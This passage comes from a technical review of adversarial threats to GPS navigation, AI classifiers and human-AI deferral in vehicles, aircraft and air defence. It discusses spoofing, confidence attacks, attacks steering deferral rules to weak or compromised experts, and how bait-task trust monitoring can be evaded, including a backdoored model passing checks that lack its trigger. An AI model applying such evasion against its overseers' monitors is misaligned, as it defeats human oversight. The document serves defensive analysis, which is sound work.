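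Many GPS receivers have a similar weakness. They check whether the measurements from different satellites agree on one position, but Aviation Week's *Spoofing* reports a warning from the flight-software company APG that false signals can sometimes pass this check if they copy the geometry of the real satellites.

A car with lidar is better protected against GPS spoofing. The opponent controls the GPS reading but not the laser scan, so a spoofed GPS position should conflict with the lidar position. This protection lasts only while the filter keeps accepting the lidar position.

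A false position is also hard to detect when it moves as a real vehicle might. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) notes that traditional methods struggle to detect gradual shifts, and proposes a detector for such shifts. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* (Jung and Yoon, 2025) found in experiments that checks against motion sensors could miss false GPS values altogether. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) concludes that numerical agreement inside the navigation system may not be enough to show that its position is right.

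### Interference with aircraft in 2026

Most aircraft that receive false GPS signals are probably not the intended targets. Armed forces use spoofing mainly against drones and military aircraft, and the signals spread into civil airspace. Jamming, which drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, also affects airliners.

The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) listed 49 flight information regions, the blocks that make up the world's airspace, as affected in the 30 days to 25 November 2026. It marked ten of them for spoofing, including Sofia, Bucharest, Tallinn, Baghdad and Delhi. It listed 43 regions as affected in the last seven days of that period.

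These figures depend partly on the aircraft's own uncertainty estimates. Each aircraft broadcasts its position with an integrity category from 0 to 11, where 11 means the position is good to within 7.5 metres and 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. EASA uses category 7 as the border between good and bad, and calculates the share of aircraft with bad values in each region. It also looks for pairs of positions that imply an impossible speed, which may indicate spoofing, and compares its results with reported incidents. The method is better at detecting jamming and crude spoofing than successful deception, because an aircraft whose receiver smoothly followed a false signal might broadcast a wrong position with a good category.

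Counts of individual cases vary even more with the method. Latvia's air traffic service recorded 379 cases of GPS interference from January to April 2026, 5 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026). This small fall is weak evidence of improvement, especially as European guidance now lets airlines omit jamming that didn't affect safety from their reports to the authorities. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025) gives a much larger number for the wider region, where Sweden and five neighbouring countries found that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, and more than 27 per cent of flights that April.

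*GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airline trade association IATA, counts about 1.5 million GPS signal losses between August 2021 and December 2025 among airlines that share their flight data. This total is a poor measure of spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still has a signal. IATA is developing a separate measure of spoofing.

Estimates of spoofing are rough. The training company FlightSafety quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration figure of about 900 reports a day worldwide in June 2025, in *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S*. A Honeywell manager told Aviation Week that EASA had counted 6,000 events in 2024, and that the true number was believed to be 50 times higher. Honeywell sells anti-spoofing equipment, and the two figures cover different periods and probably different areas.

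In July 2026, EASA warned in *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) that interference had become more intense and sophisticated, with more severe effects. The agency considers spoofing more dangerous than jamming because crews notice it later, and no cockpit alert distinguishes between the two. The false terrain warnings that pilots obeyed in simulators also occur in real flights, where they have led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control.

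The effects can continue after the aircraft has left the area. EASA warns that a misleading position may appear later in the flight, for instance during the approach to landing. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

### Defences and their limits

The most useful defence is a position from a source that the opponent can't affect with the same signal. EASA advises crews to check their position against ground radio beacons and satellite time against another clock. It also tells airlines to make sure before a flight that their backup systems don't depend on satellites.

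Dependence on GPS is easy to overlook. Many aircraft use GPS to correct drift in their inertial navigation systems, which track movement from accelerometers and gyroscopes. The inertial system itself receives no outside signal to spoof, but EASA lists errors in the combined position among the symptoms of spoofing. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) mentions that severe interference has also disrupted the inspection flights that check the calibration of ground beacons. The industry has spent years removing these beacons to save money and rely on satellites, a trend that a working group of pilots, controllers and manufacturers wants to reverse.

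Shen and colleagues suggest detecting GPS spoofing in cars with a camera that detects lane markings. Both attacks in their study took the car out of its lane, which a camera should detect regardless of the GPS position. In 2020, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras. The camera would raise false alarms where markings are worn or when the car changes lanes on purpose. An attacker can also deceive it with marks on the road, but would have to match them to the false GPS position.

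Some receivers can detect spoofing by using several antennas to measure the direction each signal comes from. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, whereas a single transmitter sends all its false signals from the same direction. Many vehicles lack the special hardware this requires. In February 2026, Europe's standards body for aviation equipment had only just begun to evaluate antennas of this type for civil aircraft.

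Checking whether reported movement is physically plausible is cheap because it needs no new sensor. If an airliner's reported position jumps 100 kilometres in ten seconds, the implied speed is 36,000 kilometres an hour and the system can reject it. Comparing ground speed with airspeed catches some smaller errors, because the difference should match the wind. But these checks only limit how fast an attacker can shift the reported position. If the false position drifts gradually, the implied movement stays within what the aircraft could do, and detecting the deception takes time.

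With authentication, the satellite adds a cryptographic code to its signal that a forger can't produce, and the receiver rejects messages without a valid one. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that civil GPS had no such protection and that adding it would require major changes to satellites and receivers. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authentication to civilian users since 2025, but it helps only receivers that can check the codes. An opponent can also record genuine signals and resend them after a delay. The codes remain valid, but the delay changes the distances, and therefore the position, that the receiver calculates.

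A better filter would reduce the number of vulnerable periods. Shen and colleagues regard this as a fundamental remedy, but Apollo already had expensive sensors and professional tuning, and they saw no sign of the necessary advance in sensing. A simpler precaution, based on how the gain is calculated, would be to require a second, independent source before accepting a large correction when the filter's variance is high. This would limit take-overs but slow recovery from genuine errors, and it fails if there is no second source.

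Detecting an attack also doesn't restore the correct position. A self-driving car that rejects its GPS and no longer has a reliable position estimate may have to stop, and Shen and colleagues point out that it may do so in the middle of a motorway lane because it can't locate the hard shoulder. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop traffic. Shen and colleagues therefore prefer defences that correct the estimate to ones that only raise an alarm.

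An airliner can't stop, so its crew falls back on ground beacons or asks a controller for headings. This works well for one aircraft, but when interference covers a whole region, many crews ask at once, and EASA warns that the extra work can overload both pilots and controllers.

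## Showing uncertainty to operators and handing them the hard cases

A navigation filter acts on its own uncertainty estimate, but most classifiers need a person to act on theirs. The system can show the estimate beside each answer and let the operator judge how much to rely on that answer. It can also use the estimate to decide which cases to defer, so that the operator handles only the doubtful ones. Either way, the estimate helps only if it changes what the operator does and the operator can do better than the model.

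### Confidence scores on the display

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed. Each person answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

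| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy | People who noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points | |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

People lost about two-fifths of the benefit when the displayed figure was off by ten points, and most of them thought the figure was right. Confidence attacks can cause much larger errors, though operators might notice those more easily.

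In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but their results did not improve significantly. Participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, even though these were as good as before. A crew that learns of an attack on the AI's confidence scores could likewise discard correct labels along with the false scores.

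People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if it always misleads in the same way. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people predict whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was most common. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. Participants learned after each of 50 trials whether they had been right. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, their accuracy rose from 62 to 86 per cent with ordinary scores, from 55 to 87 per cent with inflated ones, and from 62 to 88 per cent with deflated ones.

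A fourth group saw reversed scores, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose only from 42 to 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of them failed to learn the pattern. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

where *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is sensitivity to its confidence. Someone who faces inflated scores only has to lower *b*. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −1, for example, a stated 88 per cent counts as 73 per cent. Reversed scores require a negative *w*, which means giving up the belief that confidence is a good sign. The most damaging confidence attacks, which raise wrong answers and lower right ones, create this harder problem. An opponent who attacks only some tracks makes it harder still, because any correction the crew has learned will then be wrong for the other tracks.

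Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people did better with skewed scores, and another in which scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. These results conflict with the city experiment, so the effect evidently depends on the task and the people.

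One explanation is that the operator knows things the model doesn't. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 tracks a 70 per cent chance of being hostile, and 70 of them are. An officer who has heard radio reports suspects 50 of the tracks, of which 45 are hostile. Of the other 50, 25 are hostile. The 70 per cent score is calibrated overall, but it is too low for the tracks the officer suspects and too high for the rest. The remedy, which Nalisnick and colleagues credit to Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The officer would have to give a judgement before the system could show its score.

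An operator's judgement may not stay independent of the AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines whether people's confidence in themselves drifts towards the confidence an AI displays. If it does, an attack that inflates the model's confidence score could also make the operator surer of his own wrong answer.

The way a system presents its advice may change how often people follow it without helping them tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several forms of advice and found that participants followed the AI more often with some than with others, but the form made no difference to how well they picked out its errors. The AI was 75 per cent accurate. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5 per cent of all trials: 20.8 per cent where it was correct and 9.7 per cent where it was wrong. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the right answer,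 the team would have been right 63.9 per cent of the time, 11 points less than the AI alone.

### Sets of possible answers

Prediction sets are another way to show an operator the model's uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested them in a preregistered trial with 450 people. The tasks were to recognise an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in an online comment, and say what kind of thing a proper name referred to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty.

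People given conformal sets were more accurate than the other two groups on all three tasks. The sets were as likely as the fixed lists to contain the right answer, so the benefit came from their smaller average size and the doubt they conveyed. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

People with conformal sets beat the model alone only on the object task, where even people without help did better than the model's 83 per cent. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59 per cent of the time, while the model's top answer was right 67 per cent of the time.

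Participants chose an answer from the conformal set 92 to 99 per cent of the time, close to the stated chance that the set contained the right answer. Relying on the set this much is sensible when the guarantee holds. If an opponent's new decoy caused the set to omit the right label, operators would probably still choose from it, although the trial didn't test this.

A prediction set also doesn't show which of its members is more credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. An officer who sees {drone, decoy} can't tell whether the model scored the two as equally likely or one as much more likely. Cresswell and colleagues tested only labels, so their findings may not apply to ranges, such as an estimated speed of 40 to 60 metres per second.

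### Deferral by threshold and by learned rule

The simplest deferral rule sends a case to the operator if the model's highest probability is below a threshold τ:

defer if max P(label | input) < τ

This rule does not account for the operator's accuracy. Suppose the model is 60 per cent sure about each of two tracks. One is close enough for the officer to identify by camera with 90 per cent accuracy. The other is far away in cloud, where the officer is right half the time. A threshold of 80 per cent sends both to the officer, who will make 0.6 errors on average. Leaving the distant track to the model reduces this to 0.5.

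In learning to defer, a system learns from past cases that include both the operator's answer and the truth. Training minimises the average of this loss:

loss = ℓ(model's answer, truth) if the model decides

loss = ℓ(operator's answer, truth) if the system defers

If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the best rule is

defer if P(operator is right | input) > max P(label | input)

The threshold is now the operator's own chance of being right, which varies from case to case. Training uses a smoother substitute for the loss, because a count of errors changes in whole-number jumps and gives the training method no slope to follow.

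The operator's ability also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) notes that most earlier methods assume it is fixed. Its method uses the operator's recent results to anticipate fatigue and other changes, and it outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. It needs quick feedback on which answers were right, and an air-defence crew often lacks this. An opponent might exploit the method by sending a run of hard decoys that makes the operator look unreliable, so the system gives later cases to the model.

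Nalisnick and colleagues point out that an operator can beat a model that makes perfect use of its input only with information the model lacks, such as a radio call from a friendly pilot. But if the system can't observe that information, it can't identify the cases the operator would get right. Real models are far from perfect, so an operator may also beat one by reading the same picture better. When the operator's advantage comes from a radio call, though, they need to be able to take over a case that the system hasn't deferred.

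### When a team beats both its members

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The teams beat both in only 30 per cent of cases.

A team can gain only where one member is right and the other is wrong. If the model's error rate is *e*_M, the operator's is *e*_H, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

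P(both wrong) = *e*_M*e*_H + ρ√(*e*_M(1 − *e*_M)*e*_H(1 − *e*_H))

Suppose the model misreads 10 per cent of tracks and the operator misreads 20 per cent.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Model errors that the operator could correct, per 100 tracks | Highest possible team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8 | 98% |
| 0.33 | 6% | 4 | 94% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

In the last row, the operator misreads every track that the model misreads, so no deferral rule can improve on the model. The other two rows assume a rule that always picks whichever of the two is right, and real rules fall well short of that.

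*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested threshold rules with answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small and now old language model. The questions covered factual knowledge, long documents, reasoning and the detection of deception. The model alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to 69.3 per cent, 0.4 points above the model alone.

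The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so no deferral rule could have gained more than that. The rules achieved little of this gain because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The participants were recruited online, and trained specialists might have corrected more errors.

Xu and colleagues also gave people help on the questions about which the model was least confident. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The model alone scored 37.7 per cent, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 in the test. Participants' accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right, but only by a non-significant 5 points where it was wrong, so they mostly adopted good suggestions and seldom caught bad ones. Dividing each question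 into smaller parts improved results on several kinds of question but did not improve the detection of deception.

Operators may also struggle with the same cases as the model. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, unaided people were less accurate on the items for which the model produced larger prediction sets, so a system that defers by uncertainty would have sent them the items they found hardest. Such cases can still go to the operator, who may do better than the model, but the operator's accuracy on ordinary cases will overstate the protection this gives.

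### Deceptions that reach both model and operator

An opponent can cause the model and the operator to make errors on the same cases, for example with a decoy whose radar echo misleads both. If the opponent sends enough such decoys, a team that tests placed in the first row of the table will operate in the last row.

An officer who could recognise a tank in the original photograph has no advantage over the model if the display shows only a marker labelled "truck". When the system defers a case, it should therefore give the officer the raw image or a source that the model did not use.

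Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a person in the loop may be the most robust defence against adversarial examples, which by definition do not fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reject that definition in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave ten image networks a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye, then altered photographs of animals and vegetables to mislead the networks. When they showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, the alterations influenced what people thought they saw.

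In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that errors under brief viewing rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. They compared the altered photographs with ones that had the same alteration flipped upside down, so the extra errors did not come simply from a noisier picture. They also report 38 participants and the same image categories, so this may be the same experiment rather than a second confirmation.

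More time reduced the errors but did not remove the effect. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they were wrong 13.5 per cent of the time with altered images and 8.9 per cent when the alteration was turned upside down. The researchers accept that the alteration may have hidden useful details. In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people and no time limit, participants compared two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Their choices leaned towards the version that the networks also favoured, by roughly 3 to 7 points.

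*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer. The findings are compatible, since people can be slightly biased towards the network's wrong answer and still seldom give it. An officer with time to study the original image is therefore well protected against this kind of alteration, but less so if they only glance at it. These experiments are weak evidence about physical decoys, which may be designed to fool people too.

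Fan and colleagues point out that such studies usually test people and models separately. An operator would see the altered image together with the model's wrong label, and the label might strengthen a slight visual bias.

### Attacks on the deferral rule

A deferral rule is also a model, so an attacker can target it with adversarial examples. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems in which a rule assigns each case to the main model or to one of several experts. An untargeted attack sends the case to any model or expert other than the best one. A targeted attack sends it to a particular expert, who may be the weakest or may secretly work for the attacker.

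Their defence, SARD, trains the rule to make steadier assignments. In simplified form, it minimises

assignment loss + ν × largest change in the rule's scores under any permitted alteration

where ν sets how much weight steadiness receives. The table gives the whole system's accuracy on small photographs of 100 kinds of object.

| Situation | Standard rule | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
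| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Cases steered to either of two stronger experts | 45.4–54.4% | 62.1–62.4% |
| Cases steered to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The attacks did great damage without changing what any expert knew. SARD prevented much of it, but scored almost six points lower than the standard rule when nobody was attacking. This gap was smaller in a test on detecting objects in photographs, where an untargeted attack lowered the standard rule's score from 44.4 to 9.7 and SARD's from 43.9 to 39.0.

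SARD also has a mathematical guarantee about training. If the main model and the rule both come close to the best performance possible for their type, the system's expected loss under attack will also be close to the best possible. The guarantee covers alterations up to a chosen size but doesn't certify that any particular track will reach the right person.

The experiments also leave out shared errors. The experts were simulated, and in the photograph test each was right 94 per cent of the time on its assigned categories. Montreuil and colleagues assume that the altered input affects only the rule, so an expert answers as if the image were clean. That is a fair approximation for a person looking carefully at a slightly altered photograph, but not for an officer shown the same decoy as the model.

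*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee. The person first proposes a set of possible answers, and the AI then revises it. The designer limits how often the AI may remove a right answer that the person had included:

P(right answer missing from final set | person had included it) ≤ ε

The AI must also recover correct answers that the person missed, at a rate the designer chooses. Limiting how often the AI spoils a sound human judgement would be valuable in a contested environment, but the method was not designed to handle attacks.

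### Test tasks for vehicles, AI and analysts

Deferral assumes that the person or machine receiving the case is trustworthy. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulates a surveillance team in which any member might be compromised. Ground vehicles photograph objects, an AI agent classifies them, and a human analyst helps with doubtful cases. The members check one another's results, and a command centre plants "bait tasks" whose answers only it knows. A vehicle might photograph an object the command centre has placed, and an analyst might classify an image that others have already checked. A member who fails is reinstalled, retrained or, in the analyst's case, replaced.

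The AI is an evidential model that asks the analyst for help when its uncertainty *u* exceeds 0.25. The analyst replies with a probability *a* for each label, and the system combines it with the model's belief *b*:

final probability = *b* + *a* × *u*

Suppose the model's belief is 0.35 for "truck" and 0.25 for "car", which leaves an uncertainty of 0.4. An analyst who is certain it is a car raises "car" to 0.65, which decides the classification. If an attack has pushed the belief in "truck" to 0.9 and the uncertainty down to 0.1, the system won't refer the case to the analyst. Even if it did, the analyst could add only 0.1 to "car", so the analyst has the least influence when the model is confidently wrong.

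Wan and colleagues give conflicting figures for their main result. In the abstract, they report about 80 per cent mission success under high attack rates, eight times the baseline. In the detailed results, they report about 70 per cent at the highest attack rate, with the baseline below 10 per cent. In the conclusion, they report about 60 per cent and a sixfold improvement. All three sets of figures show a large advantage over a team with no defences.

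That baseline is weak because its members ignore even open disagreement. A fairer comparison is with a team that shares information and removes suspects without first giving them a bait task. When the simulated members were most vulnerable, this team succeeded in about 60 per cent of missions, while the full system succeeded in more than 80 per cent. The extra security raised operating costs by 20 to 30 per cent, according to the conclusion.

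No real people took part. Each attack on the analyst had a 5 per cent chance of success, compared with 10 per cent for the AI and 30 per cent for a vehicle. Wan and colleagues attribute the analyst's low figure to security training but cite no measurement for it. When they varied the rates, up to 20 per cent for the analyst, the full system still performed best.

The simulation also treats a wrong answer to a bait task as a sign of compromise, but honest analysts make mistakes too. An analyst who classifies 95 per cent of test images correctly has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one error in 20 tests, and that error would lead the command centre to replace a loyal and competent person. Replacement takes only five missions' time because the simulation has trained analysts standing by, and few units in the field could count on having them. Analysts who know that one mistake may remove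 them might also work more slowly or avoid firm answers.

Trust between members depends on agreement. When the AI and the analyst give the same classification, the system counts the task as credible and raises the trust scores of everyone involved. A decoy that fools both would therefore make the team look more reliable. The trust score is

trust = (credible tasks + 10) / (all tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001*t*)

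where *t* is the time elapsed, and a score below 0.3 triggers a bait task. If *t* rises by one with each task, a member who fails every task from the start reaches that level after about 23 tasks. A member with 100 credible tasks behind him could fail about 170 more. The periodic tests that Wan and colleagues also describe for analysts would catch some of these failures sooner.

Bait tasks work only if a compromised member can't recognise them. A model with a backdoor may pass every bait task that lacks its trigger. The image data were also unlike those from a real mission. The AI trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs with no category for people or trees, two of the five types of object the team had to find. Wan and colleagues plan to test the system with real vehicles and human operators, and to study how bait tasks affect trust within the team.

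## Limits set by computing time and human attention

Second sensors, bait tasks and human checks all take time, and an approaching aircraft may not leave much. In a hypothetical case, an aircraft 30 kilometres away and flying at 250 metres per second arrives in two minutes. If an interception takes 40 seconds, the crew has 80 seconds to decide. In that time the sensor has to collect enough readings, the computer has to produce an answer and the officer has to check it, and a faster processor shortens only the computer's step.

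### Computing time

Methods for estimating uncertainty differ mainly in how many times a network has to run. An evidential or distance-based model runs once, a deep ensemble often runs five networks, and Monte Carlo dropout may run the same network 10 or 20 times. For one task, *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports about 23 billion operations for an ordinary network, 93 billion for an ensemble of four, 233 billion for dropout and 372 billion for a variational Bayesian network. BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing weights, but it needs as many operations as four separate networks.

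*GraphPerf-RT* (2025) gives latencies for a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices:

| Method | Runs | Latency | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 1 | 2.0 ms | 140 MB |
| Evidential model | 1 | 2.1 ms | 142 MB |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 10.5 ms | 620 MB |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 | 42.0 ms | 142 MB |

The paper presents all four latencies as measurements, but the last two, 10.5 and 42.0, are exactly 5 and 20 times 2.1, so they are probably calculations. The network is also small, and it predicts how long software will take to run. The ratios between methods are therefore more useful here than the times themselves.

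With the low-compute estimate, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time contained it 99.9 per cent of the time, or 87.3 per cent without an extra term in training. The paper treats the excess coverage as a safety margin, but in a system that defers uncertain cases to an operator, intervals that are too wide would send the operator cases that the model could have decided.

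The latency of repeated runs matters less for a small network, where even 42 milliseconds is a tiny part of 80 seconds, than for large image networks, which have to keep up with a video camera. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which proposes an evidential method for robots, calls this latency "prohibitive for real-time robotics", but that is too broad a claim for small networks. The detector in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), which looks for unfamiliar objects in a vehicle's surroundings, takes 13.3 milliseconds per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful board. That is 75 frames a second, three times the safety target of 25. Five such detectors running in turn would take 67 milliseconds per frame and process only 15 frames a second.

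Computing time also depends on the number of objects. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) describes a bird classifier that takes 3.2 milliseconds per bird on a Jetson Orin Nano and allows 30 milliseconds per video frame. If it classified birds one at a time, it could process nine per frame, while an ensemble of three such networks could process only three. An opponent who sends many drones at once may therefore slow the computer as well as the crew, unless the designer has left spare capacity.

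Fewer runs are often enough. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested networks that label every pixel of an image, and found that ten dropout runs kept 99.8 per cent of the full set's ability to flag errors with a third of the computation. The number of runs is only a rough guide to latency, however. Five dropout runs took 0.24 seconds, while an ensemble of five networks took 3.9 seconds. The ensemble was better calibrated, but running one network on six altered copies of the image flagged errors better and took 0.86 seconds.

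Five networks can run at the same time on separate processors in about the time one takes, but a small drone would have to carry and power those processors. On microcontrollers, the tiny processors in many sensors, five networks may not fit in memory, and *TCUQ* (2025) allows for this in its comparisons.

### What extra computing buys under attack

Evidential models are fast, but an attack can cause errors without raising their reported uncertainty. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), a simple attack on small photographs lowered such a model's accuracy while its uncertainty stayed low. A system that sent only uncertain cases to the operator would not have sent most of these errors. The remedy was a training term that penalises evidence for wrong labels, but its strength needs careful tuning, and some settings made adversarial training ineffective.

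Adversarial training doesn't reliably fix the uncertainty estimate either. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared existing versions and found that several made models more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their errors as uncertain. The paper's alternative trains an evidential model against attacks on its evidence, so that these attacks change the evidence as little as possible. The paper reports a better balance between accuracy and uncertainty, using no more computing than other adversarial training.

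Steady evidence would also help, by limiting how far an attack can change the model's confidence. The evidential formulas add one to the evidence for each label. If an attack can change the logarithm of each result by at most ρ, each label's probability changes by a factor of at most *e*^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, an attacker could raise a confidence of 0.60 to at most 0.73, and a system with a threshold of 0.8 would still defer the case. Training pushes ρ down but doesn't guarantee any particular value.

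Slower methods can also be deceived. One such method runs the model on several slightly altered copies of an image and checks whether its answer stays the same. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) measured how often this kind of check rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The check scored 83 per cent against the weakest attack and 73 per cent against the strongest, while the model's ordinary confidence scored 37 and 2 per cent. When the attacker adapted to the check, its score against the strongest attack fell to 5 per cent, because the model's answers had become more stable on attacked images than on clean ones.

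Evidence conflicts on whether ensembles resist attacks better. Galil and El-Yaniv found that larger ensembles were more resistant to confidence attacks, but in the preliminary tests of *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), deep ensembles were the least robust method and dropout was the most robust. The best reason to give an ensemble the extra computing time it needs is still its record on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has designed to fool it. Gillis and Trappenberg mention that an evidential model can be improved on such inputs with less computation by adding a measure of how densely the training data cluster around the new case.

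### How many readings a detector needs

Detecting a false signal can require waiting for more sensor readings, however fast the processor is. If the signal adds a small, constant shift to readings that otherwise contain only random noise, detecting it takes a long run of readings. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, examines readings one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough to decide whether the shift is present.

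Measure each reading *z* in standard deviations of the noise, and let *d* be the suspected shift in the same units. Each reading then adds this amount to a running total:

step = *d* × *z* − *d*² / 2

The step is positive if the shift makes the reading more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. With a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the test

- raises an alarm if the total reaches ln((1 − β) / α)
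- clears the sensor if the total falls to ln(β / (1 − α))
- takes another reading otherwise.

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and a miss rate of 5 per cent, the limits are 6.86 and −2.99. When the shift is real, 95 per cent of tests end at the upper limit and 5 per cent at the lower one, so the average final total is about 0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 2.99 = 6.36. The total rises by *d*²/2 per reading on average, which gives

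average readings with a real shift ≈ 6.36 / (*d*² / 2)

A similar calculation gives the time needed to clear a sound sensor. At ten readings a second, the results are:

| Size of shift | Readings if the shift is real | Time | Readings if there is no shift | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 13 | 1.3 seconds | 6 | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.5 | 51 | 5 seconds | 24 | 2.4 seconds |
| 0.1 | 1,270 | 2 minutes | 600 | 1 minute |

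In the 80 seconds before the aircraft arrives, the crew has time for the test to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, but not a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

These averages are slightly low because the total usually overshoots a limit before the test stops. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average, if the readings are independent and the size of the shift is known. A test with a fixed number of readings would need about 90 to find the half-deviation shift. Cutting the computer's latency from 42 milliseconds to 2 would shorten a five-second test by only 0.04 seconds.

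Accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens the time needed to detect a real shift by only about a third. Halving the sensor's noise doubles *d* and cuts that time to a quarter. More frequent readings also help if their errors are independent, but readings taken close together often share the same error.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent applies to each test, so false alarms accumulate when tests are frequent. A detector that looks for the half-deviation shift and starts again every 2.4 seconds runs about 1,500 tests an hour and raises roughly one and a half false alarms in that time. Twenty such detectors would raise about 30 an hour, and someone has to look at each one.

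A patient attacker has an advantage, because halving the shift makes detection take four times as long. A smaller shift does less immediate harm, but small errors can accumulate in some systems, such as navigation filters. If the attacker can make false readings indistinguishable from genuine ones, *d* is zero and collecting more readings will not reveal the attack.

### The operator's queue

An operator's time runs out sooner than the average workload suggests. Suppose a system handles 600 cases an hour and one operator needs a minute to check each case it defers. If the system defers 5 per cent, the operator has 30 checks an hour and is busy half the time. If an attacker raises the share to 15 per cent, 90 minutes of work arrive every hour and the backlog grows by 30 cases an hour. To do this, the attacker has to push the system's confidence below the deferral threshold in 60 of the 570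 cases an hour that it would otherwise not defer.

Delays grow well before the officer runs out of time, because cases arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly a minute, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait in minutes = load / (2 × (1 − load))

where the load is the share of the officer's time in use.

| Share deferred | Checks an hour | Load | Average wait before a check |
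|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 9% | 54 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 15% | 90 | 150% | Grows by 30 minutes every hour |

A crew with 80 seconds to decide needs five seconds for the sequential test and 60 for the officer's check, which leaves 15 seconds to wait for the officer. The officer is free for half of the deferred cases when 5 per cent of cases are deferred, but for only one in ten when 9 per cent are. An attacker can therefore prevent most urgent checks from being finished in time, even while the officer's total workload stays within capacity.

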